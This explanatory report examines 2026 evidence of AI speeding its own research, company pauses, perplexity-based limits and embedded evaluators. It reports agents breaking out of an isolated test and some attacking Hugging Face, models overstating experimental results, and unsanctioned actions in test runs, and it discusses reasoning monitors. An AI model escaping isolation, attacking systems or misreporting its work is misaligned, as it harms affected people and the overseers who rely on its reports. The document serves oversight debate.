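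The two statements could both be true. Research often gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google DeepMind's index rose by 10 points both last year and this year, but would have risen by only 7 this year without AI's help. The company could then truthfully report no acceleration while Kavukcuoglu truthfully called AI a major factor. The explanation for Argon is harder to reconcile with the interview, because in October the company credited computing power and investment. The company may have learned more by late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been talking about later models.

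Epoch AI tested a more demanding ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

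This was a single method, and the companies have released stronger models since. The result can still fit METR's finding, because a model that can't invent a good training method can write the code for a researcher's idea, run the experiments and find the mistakes. Favaro and Clark argued in June that most AI progress comes from that kind of work, since new ideas that change the field arrive years apart. If they are right, AI could double the pace of research well before it could pass Epoch AI's test.

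### Differences of fact and of definition

| Source | What it measures | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Code merged per engineer | 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Google DeepMind, October | Growth in its own capability index | Its earlier trend | No significant change |
| Epoch AI, October | A model's gain from a new training method | The gain from a human method | 15% and 2% |
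| METR, November | Growth in Anthropic's index | Before October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| Anthropic's threshold | A year of AI progress, observed or expected | An average year from 2018 to 2024 | Met if at least twice as much |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from definitions. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement, by which they meant an AI that builds its successor alone. In November, Kavukcuoglu attributed Google DeepMind's gains to recursive self-improvement, using the term for an AI that helps build its successor. METR's doubling and Anthropic's threshold also have different baselines, so Anthropic could accept METR's estimate and still deny that its current models had reached the threshold.

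Other differences are factual. Anthropic's index bent upwards, while Google DeepMind's did not. Both could be right, since each describes its own company and tests. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research, or its progress before October 2025 may have been slow enough to make the later rise look steep. Google DeepMind could also have missed a recent change that appears only in its newest unreleased models, just as Anthropic's change did not appear in its public models. An outside assessment of Google DeepMind on the same terms as METR's would help decide between these explanations.

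The sharpest factual disagreement is between METR and Anthropic's August risk report, because both describe the same company at about the same time. METR saw the private evidence and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic could let others check that judgment by publishing its August estimate beside METR's, without revealing which techniques caused the acceleration.

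## Calls to slow down and delayed training runs in autumn 2026

If AI is speeding up its own development, safety researchers have less time to keep up. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were giving this as a reason to slow down. Over the next three months, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry and delayed some of their own work. Outsiders know about the delays mainly from the companies themselves.

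### From Hugging Face to the September essay

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI models working on tasks by themselves) found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

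OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He used the phrase to describe the AI produced by the first stage of training, which has abilities that its makers find hard to predict. Amodei linked to the essay when he wrote that AI was starting to build better AI across the industry.

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 12 September, days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI. Amodei wanted to slow down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and because of the Hugging Face incident. The incident had done little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He feared that such a swarm might be possible in 6 to 12 months, between March and September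 2027.

He assumes in his forecast that models will become more capable without becoming better behaved. There was already some evidence against this, since Astra had behaved much better than an older OpenAI model in simulations based on the July incident. But Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had also happened at Anthropic, partly because it had not filtered out all of its broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

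Amodei said he had not supported calls for a six-month pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have learned little about future dangers from the models of that time, which could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these problems, and he believed an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

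He proposed three steps. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae called this a serious measure but pointed out that letting outsiders watch is different from slowing down, and that any slowdown in the plan depended on others.

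Ten days later, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The release was consistent with the essay, in which Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but it shows how little the September proposal required of Anthropic's products.

### Replies from rivals and governments

Altman and Musk backed Amodei immediately, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, was more guarded, writing that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

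Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. Freedom Bunker reported that he told the companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Sacks had made much the same argument. Competitors who jointly agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged this and asked the American government for an exemption. Zuckerberg's alternative avoids the legal problem, but a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden and has no assurance that the others will be careful.

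President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's response was just as negative. Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion. He wanted to cooperate with China on safety but also to deny it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that the United States would keep its lead during a slowdown.

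The US and Chinese governments did agree on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set it up.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's August pauses came before Amodei's essay. It had stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August.

What happened in September is less clear. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI did not name the models whose training and evaluation it had paused in September for safety and security work, or say how long the pause lasted. The Indian Express reported in September that OpenAI had paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks and that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. But those details match the August pauses, and according to OpenAI the large run had restarted two weeks before the article appeared. The article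 is therefore not reliable evidence of how long the September pause lasted.

OpenAI may have paused again later in September, perhaps for reasons related to the problems that led it to cancel the release of Astra 6.1 on the 28th. Or it may have given an imprecise date for the earlier pause. In either case, pausing evaluation as well as training would make sense, since the agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

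OpenAI described the competitive disadvantage as real but did not estimate its size. It complained that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Other companies could say the same about OpenAI, because it has not published enough about the September pause for anyone to copy or check it.

### What Anthropic delayed

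In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards the law he wanted. The most prominent was a delay to its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He said that Anthropic had delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then.

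Those dates allow for a wide range of delays. A run planned for 20 November that starts on 1 January is six weeks late, while one planned for 1 November that starts on 31 January is thirteen weeks late. The finished model may be delayed by less than the run itself, because researchers can keep improving their training methods while they wait, and a run that starts in January may be more efficient than one that started in November.

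Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had used the delay to move dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The transfers may set the company back more than the delay, because a company can make up for a late start only if it still has the people to work faster.

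Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and has postponed the full internal use of one such model, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The pause must be very recent or apply only to newer models, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November.

The last measure concerns recursive self-improvement. After training a model more advanced than any before it, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before letting that model help improve the abilities of later ones. The company can still use the model for safety, alignment and security work once it has cleared it for internal use. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

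The effect of a waiting period depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company finishes a frontier model every 100 days. A 14-day wait leaves each model 86 days to help with capabilities research before its successor is ready. A 60-day wait leaves 40 days, and a 90-day wait leaves 10. Researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, so the rule slows the loop without stopping it, and Anthropic's version would slow it only a little.

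Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research, and that nobody has said who checks the 14 days or records what the new model was used for. An embedded evaluator could do both. Until an evaluator publishes such a check, outsiders can rely only on Anthropic's own statement that it follows the rule.

The evidence for the training delay is better, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its October prospectus, saying it was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. But the prospectus is a company document, and no outsider has confirmed the original date or the reason. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The voluntary measures in November narrowed the gap between what Anthropic asked of the industry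 and what it did itself.

### The shares on 30 November

Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days when Amodei announced the delay. They rose about 10% during that day's trading, to $101.10, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. A critic could take the rise as proof that warnings are good for business, or that investors saw no real sacrifice in the delay.

The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence for either. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote, and other investors could buy in anticipation. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) reported that AI shares in general were also recovering, and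 classed the training delay as neutral news. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month.

A 10% move was also fairly ordinary for this stock. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reported that the stock had fallen as low as $73.85 on 25 November. On the last trading day before the essay, it closed at $91.88, 24% above that low. On 3 December it rose another 8.3%.

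Index purchases don't guarantee a rise, either. SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Anthropic's price shows at most that any alarm about the delay was too small to outweigh everything else that affected the shares that day. To isolate the essay's effect, an analyst would need to compare Anthropic's price with those of similar companies in the minutes around the essay's publication. Even a clear effect wouldn't establish the motive, because shares can rise as easily after a sincere announcement as after an insincere one.

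### A limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI made a different kind of proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits to how well their models predict text, and not exceed a limit until people can monitor and understand AI well enough. He published OpenAI's scores, although this would let competitors see how far the company had got.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. If the logarithm is natural, a score of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L).

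OpenAI did not state which logarithm it used. The table uses natural logarithms because Pachocki treats the score as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error. ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* explains that researchers usually calculate this loss with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the first, second and fourth probabilities would be about 50%, 53% and 59%.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
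|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which low probabilities pull down more than they would an ordinary average. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 90% and the next 20% gets the same score as one that gives each about 42%. The test uses a fixed sample of OpenAI's own computer code that the models did not see in training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The probabilities would be different for a novel or a newspaper.

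The rise from 37% to 47% compounds with each token. Over 20 tokens, about a line or two of code, the recent model typically gives the correct sequence a probability about 100 times as high as GPT-3.5 does. Pachocki thinks such gains underlie most of the abilities that appear later. When OpenAI moved to a model that scored about 0.76, it began solving open problems in mathematics that researchers had long worked on. He thinks AI could produce a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers could learn to monitor the results.

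Mowshowitz accepts that account of events but doubts that it shows what caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, because everything about the models was improving over the same period and other parts of their training may have contributed as much. OpenAI's chart partly supports him. It shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and was far more capable, so a limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress.

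Pachocki admits that models can do much more than their perplexity suggests when they reason step by step before answering. If companies agreed to stop at 0.70, one of them could stop pretraining at 0.71 and keep making its model more capable by other means. He therefore wants the limits to include other measurements, which he has not specified.

He acknowledges three more problems:

- Companies use different test data and training data, so their scores are not directly comparable.
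- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. A given score does not reveal whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.
- Some of the text is impossible to predict, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. Near the floor, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large gain in ability.

Scores are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model scores 0.8 on tokens that average four characters, and another scores 0.6 on tokens that average three. The second score looks better, but both come to 0.2 per character. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that correcting for this changed some models' perplexity by more than 20%. That relative change is about as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's recent model.

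Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its model on OpenAI's data and dividing the text in the same way. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said companies might later need to report a score per byte of text and would need other test data. Anthropic has published no scores. Mowshowitz called on it to do so but noted that securities law might prevent this until at least 14 December, when restrictions following a share offering end.

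Perplexity does have advantages as a basis for limits. A company can measure it during a training run and stop at an agreed point, whereas many dangerous abilities become apparent only after training. It is also a better basis than computing power, which some laws use to define the most advanced models. Companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a limit on it weakens every year. A limit on perplexity would account for most such improvements in pretraining.

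Pachocki did not propose a figure for the first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted. He expects major new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but did not suggest stopping at either number. A figure would be premature in one sense, because it would apply only to OpenAI's code and nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which score. Companies would first have to choose a common test.

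They would also have to decide what milestone would permit them to go further. Pachocki's example was a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) pointed out that the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without those answers, a company could reach the limit, declare its monitoring good enough and continue.

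In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI repeated the proposal in more general terms. It argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they could not begin to understand it, so there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. This is a stronger claim than the usual one that AI is safe once its goals are right, and it would justify holding back a model that had passed every alignment test. But OpenAI did not explain how to convert perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, into a distance from human intelligence.

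Xataka suspected in *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* that OpenAI also wanted to become the industry's reference point. A standard built on OpenAI's test data would help it do so. But OpenAI gave something up immediately by publishing its scores, and Microsoft has already used the test. That makes the disclosure more useful to outsiders than the statement about limits, which doesn't commit the company to a particular number.

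### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay was more specific about the law. The table compares his five principles, as Mathur and Freedom Bunker described them, with what Anthropic already does voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a frontier model or using it internally | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs |
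| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release | Agreed to closer testing with the American government before releases |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside reviewers with employee-like access | Admitted a team of six from METR |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve future ones; an agency could extend this | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
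| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety | Delayed its next training run until it is satisfied with its own progress |

The power to block internal use would fix a weakness in the plan he published in June, which covered deployment and might have let a company keep using a blocked model for its own research. The fifth principle resembles Anthropic's old promise to pause, except that a government agency would set the thresholds and the rule would bind every frontier company. Binding every company addresses Anthropic's main argument for dropping the promise, that a company pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace.

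Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points.

The calls to slow down are in some tension with a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress, which Politico reported on 16 October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. After the leak, Anthropic said it would change the wording on state laws.

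Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. Amodei's principles are much stronger, and he may have hardened his position in response to the criticism. But they are still an outline, and he named no bill or congressional sponsor for the speed limit. Once there is a bill, the text Anthropic supports will be better evidence of what it wants than the leaked draft or the essay.

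### Evaluators inside the companies

The September plan's proposal for embedded evaluators has progressed furthest towards implementation. Amodei offered the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, except that the company could remove sensitive information. It could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

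In October, METR placed six people inside Anthropic. Security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* were divided over the arrangement. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

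METR's earlier study of Anthropic's research showed that a small group can find something important if it concentrates on one question, in that case how fast the company's models were improving. But such a group can't establish that nothing is wrong in the areas it had no time to examine.

The comparison with banks is also weak because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can compel the bank to cooperate, whereas METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to offend it, and critics such as The American Conservative doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic. METR did risk offending Anthropic in November, when it published its judgment that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. A captive evaluator would be expected to leave out such a finding, though one example doesn't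 prove that METR is independent.

Amodei's law would remove some of the dependence by making evaluators compulsory, but it would also have to specify who chooses and pays them. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluators could still favour lenient ones.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind such an attempt. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

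If OpenAI removes material, Apollo can explain how that affects Apollo's conclusions. But Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects staff from being misquoted, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only its employees may know.

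Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's September pledge. Each organisation gets only the access its assessment needs, whereas an employee who notices something unexpected can follow it up in another part of the company. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge. It called the arrangement a first phase, and Mowshowitz hoped that more would follow.

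Mowshowitz later made a similar complaint about the industry as a whole, writing that the companies were doing good things but were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly because they had trade secrets to protect. Protecting them is reasonable, especially from METR, which now works inside two direct competitors. But Amodei and Altman could have foreseen this concern when they promised employee-like access in September, and neither qualified the promise to allow for it.

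### Too much regulation, or too little

Some critics think Amodei's law would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the AI in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

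The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. Tech Trenches replied that a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs as Anthropic with a fraction of its money. That objection is fair for the testing and evaluation requirements, which would cost a smaller firm nearly as much. It applies less to the waiting period, which would most burden the companies whose best models contribute most to their research, probably including Anthropic.

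Another objection is that an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead if it set American companies back by the full 90 days, and more if every new model required another wait. In practice the setback would be smaller, because companies could keep using older models for research. Amodei proposes slowing China down too, with tighter controls on chips. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

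Some lawmakers want to go much further than Amodei. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. In November, Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei agrees that allowing AI to build its own successors without human involvement would be dangerous, but his waiting period would still let AI assist with that work.

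Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose the benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The first reason would not apply to a pause that included China and that everyone could verify. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause on those terms or would still oppose it for his other two reasons.

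## Are the warnings sincere, and do they serve the companies?

Many critics of the calls to slow down attacked the companies' motives. Their accusations conflate whether AI executives believe their warnings with whether the warnings help their companies. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fires are still a real danger. Its sales could be the same whether or not its managers believe their advertisements.

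A warning that benefits a company is weaker evidence of what its executives believe, because an executive who privately thought the danger was nonsense would also have a reason to talk about it. Their beliefs are easier to judge from what they said before they had anything to sell, what they say in private and what they have given up. Whether the warnings help a company depends on how customers, investors and lawmakers respond.

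### Warnings older than the companies

In 2023 Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company with fine plans for the climate, but in October 2026 he defended the companies' sincerity. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) called the stories about hidden commercial motives "clearly false". He argued that the leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, that experts outside the companies were just as worried, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

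Amodei is the best example of the first point. In October 2013 he discussed strategy at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and others who shared the concern. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

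This is strong evidence about Amodei. He already wanted the leading developers to coordinate when he had no company of his own to protect, nine years before he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The argument is weaker for Altman, who also warned of catastrophe before OpenAI existed but later changed his emphasis several times as the company's circumstances changed. An early warning shows that a belief did not begin as a sales pitch, but not that the person still holds it or that business has no influence on when he mentions it.

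The old statements also support Amodei's belief that AI could be catastrophic, but not his belief that Anthropic should build it anyway. The first belief is awkward for the head of an AI company and the second is much more convenient, so he is more likely to be deceiving himself about the second. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said people there think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it themselves despite the risk, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pressing ahead. Amodei's statements from 2013 can't settle whether that reasoning is sound.

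### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander bases his claim about outside experts mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

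The research group AI Impacts runs the survey. Its *FAQ* describes the method used in 2023 and says the other rounds were very similar. The group wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and paid those who took part. About 15% took part, a total of 2,778 researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

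The response rate was only 15%, so the sample could have been skewed if worried researchers were much more willing to answer. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so activists probably did not produce the result. But the check also reveals a weakness, because people who have barely considered a question are not a good source of probabilities about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round, and AI Impacts says the answers are only rough estimates.

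An earlier survey round, from 2016, is more useful for judging motive because it came before most of the companies' warnings. OpenAI was new and Anthropic did not exist, but the median researcher already gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so the companies can't have created that worry.

Outside researchers take the danger seriously, but the typical one seems to think it is smaller or further away than some Anthropic insiders do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The median answers in the 2023 survey were 5% or 10%, to questions that either set no deadline or allowed a hundred years.

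Outsiders also disagree with one another. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark of MIT put the chance of losing control within a few decades well above 50% if the race continues without restraint. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replied that today's systems are "nowhere near" people's general abilities.

Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning and now campaign about the danger. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to speak out. LeCun, who dismisses the risk, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, which gives him the clearest commercial interest of the three today. That interest doesn't make him wrong, and neither does Amodei's interest in selling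 Claude make Amodei wrong.

### People who leave, and people who join

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years researching pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

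Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked that company in the same post. Daniel Kokotajlo also risked losing shares, worth $2 million, when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

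These sacrifices are good evidence that Coxon and Kokotajlo believe what they say, but less direct evidence of what the executives who stayed believe. Coxon's account of the executives' private fears fits with what Marks wrote and with the experience of Axios' reporters, who had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months. But Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would come under pressure to do so.

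Staying is harder to interpret than resigning. An employee who believes AI could kill everyone may stay because safety work is more effective from the inside, or because the job is interesting and pays extremely well. Observers therefore can't tell much about how worried these employees are from the fact that most of them have not resigned.

A company that talks about danger also attracts people who already fear it. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously. If one researcher in ten were deeply worried, and worried researchers were five times as likely as others to join Anthropic, about 36% of its recruits would be deeply worried before they had seen anything secret.

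This selection makes a large number of worried employees poor evidence that AI is dangerous, though it doesn't make anyone's fear less sincere. It also excludes people who think building such AI is indefensible, because they would never apply. Many of those who remain think both that AI is dangerous and that their employer is right to build it, and Anthropic needs its staff to hold both views.

A change of mind after joining is more informative, because selection can't easily explain it. Axios reported that people inside the companies had sounded "increasingly spooked" over those months. Coxon joined Anthropic for its caution but left after four months because he had come to believe it was part of the race. His fear may still be mistaken, and Axios noted that warnings this vague are impossible to validate.

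### Fear as advertising

A sincere warning can still be good advertising. The best-known version of this argument comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, who introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines criti-hype as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" around a technology.

The paper's clearest example is software marketed as recognising emotions from faces, which it cannot do reliably because people do not show emotions in a uniform way. When Senator Jeff Merkley worried in 2021 that governments would use it to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy, he was repeating the manufacturers' main selling point. According to the paper, a law based on his fear might ban the software at protests while encouraging employers to trust it in hiring, where it would misjudge people.

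Vinsel's essay was about critics who unintentionally help the seller. With AI, the critic and the seller are often the same company. Vice applied the idea to talk of AI doom in a podcast, joking that technologies could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

The advertising argument is strongest when it does not accuse anyone of lying. A manager who hears that a model can break into a well-defended network may conclude that it can also handle the company's accounts. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Fear can also create demand. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence argued that if AI is an existential threat, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Trent (2026), in *Pace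 the Frontier, Own the Referee*, adds that the same message helps Anthropic recruit staff, influence laws and raise its valuation.

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* observes that a company gives up nothing by calling for international coordination, whereas it makes a real commitment when it launches a model or sells shares. It suggests that the warnings may protect the company's reputation by letting it say "we warned you" if something goes wrong. This criticism fits the essays of June 2026 better than the training runs delayed that autumn.

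There is also evidence that fear is poor marketing. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cites a Pew poll in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and a Gallup poll in which 22% of Generation Z were excited about it. Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and said that the talk of doom had not helped. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that in the same month OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their language as some of them faced personal attacks.

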